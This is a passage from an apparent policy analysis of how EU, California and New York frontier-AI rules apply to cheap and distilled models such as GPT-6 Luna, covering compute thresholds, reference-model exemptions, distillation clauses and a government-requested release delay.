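- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, is likely to raise the risk materially.

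If the model qualifies, the lab does not have to obtain independent evaluations of that risk or give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the lab may be excused from publishing summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model. The lab still has to assess the risks itself, keep them acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the lab has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

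This shortcut suits cheap models, which usually score below a flagship the same lab has just assessed. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls the shortcut a "pretty broad ranging clause" and says it is one reason the code concentrates on frontier models.

GPT-6 Luna scored lower than GPT-6 Sol on the main biology and cybersecurity tests, but it lacks Sol's activation classifiers. To use Sol as the reference for Luna, OpenAI would have to argue that the missing safeguard does not materially raise the risk, which would be easier in cybersecurity than in virology. Because the code treats each risk separately, Luna could qualify for the shortcut in one area but not the other.

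A low price could also make it harder for a model to qualify, because the code lists the number of users and the ability to run a model at high volume as possible sources of risk. A lab should therefore consider that a low price lets attackers make more attempts.

The code also says testers need enough time for the full assessment, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Some people who tested o3 for OpenAI had less than a week, according to the *Financial Times*. But labs don't have to repeat earlier work that still applies, so a small model may need much less new testing than the lab's flagship.

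The code also exempts labs from its security commitment for any model less capable than one anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. A lab's cheap models are more likely than its flagship to qualify.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its maker is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

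Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved, which they can do in a system card. The law does not prescribe any particular test or safeguard, so the minimum a lab must do is mostly what it has promised. A lab can lower that minimum by changing its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

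The student in the worked example is well outside California's SB 53, because its training took about 7% of the law's threshold. It would need roughly 280 trillion training tokens, 14 times as many as it used, to reach the threshold. The teacher is above the threshold, but SB 53 does not extend coverage from a teacher to its student. The law does count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier model toward the threshold. As under the EU rules, a lab that prunes its flagship might therefore have to count the flagship's training, while a lab that trains a student from scratch would not.

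It is hard to tell whether these laws cover any cheap tier now on sale. The training section of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview card gives no compute figure for Sol, Terra or Luna. OpenAI published system cards for all three, but it may have done so voluntarily for Luna.

Under SB 53, the maker of a small model that falls below the threshold is "encouraged, but not required" to report a critical safety incident involving it. But the law's whistleblower rules protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including small ones.

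New York originally planned to cover models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This rule was in the first version of the state's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). In the worked example, generating the teacher's tokens would take about 7 million A100 hours under the Commission's assumptions about the chip's speed. Even at $1 an hour, that is about $7 million, so the student would have met this test.

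New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's frontier AI law in March 2026. The amendments removed the distillation clause, the requirement for a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new definition of a frontier model, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is nearly identical to California's.

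| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute for main safety duties | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Distillation | Teacher's private output counts, its training doesn't | No specific rule | Specific rule repealed |
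| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company that copies a frontier model by buying its answers could also escape both state laws, because their coverage depends on the computing power used for the company's own model. The New York law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

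### Federal proposals and the GPT-5.6 preview

Federal law could replace these state rules, and SB 53 by its own terms gives way where that happens. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June House draft that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so California's law remains in force and New York's is due to take effect on schedule.

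The US government had already delayed a cheap tier without a new law. When it asked OpenAI to limit the June preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, OpenAI held back Terra and Luna as well as Sol. OpenAI had shown the government the models before launch and told it who the partners were. The restriction lasted 13 days, until the general release on July 9.

Luna was held back along with the other two models despite its low price. It is unclear whether the government asked for all three to be held back or OpenAI chose to keep them together. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview* quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including those defending against cyberattacks.

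A request like this is a weak legal minimum. It gave OpenAI more time to test but set no standard that every competitor had to meet. Constellation Research notes that Anthropic had also withdrawn its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after government intervention, but a rival whose models were already on sale could keep winning customers while Luna was delayed.

### Whether to exempt small models

The best argument for exempting small models is that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. A company with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it on a $5 million evaluation. If such costs kept new firms out, established labs would face less competition. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

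This argument supports a revenue threshold better than a compute threshold. OpenAI took in 20 times California's annual revenue limit in a single quarter, so it can stay in business without an exemption for Luna. A compute threshold still has practical advantages, because a lab can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and regulators and scarce expert testers can concentrate on the strongest models. Without a compute threshold, a large lab might have to write a catastrophic-risk report even for a very weak model.

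Distillation weakens the case for relying on training compute, because a student model can gain skills from a teacher whose training isn't counted in the student's total. Cheap models have also become more capable, as GPT-5.6 Luna's High rating shows. California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

Wide use is another reason to regulate cheap models, but lowering the US compute thresholds would address only some of the harms from wide use. Both state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of separate conversations in which a model mishandles self-harm would not meet that definition, however much computing power went into the model. The EU code is broader, since labs following it are told to consider risks to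 public mental health when deciding which risks to assess.

The clause New York abandoned offers a compromise, because it would have covered expensive distillations of frontier models but not every small model. Regulators could also exempt new firms with low revenue and let large labs report on several model tiers in one document, as OpenAI already does.

California must review its definitions every year, starting with recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The law directs reviewers to keep "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier, so the review may raise the threshold rather than extend the definition to cheaper models.
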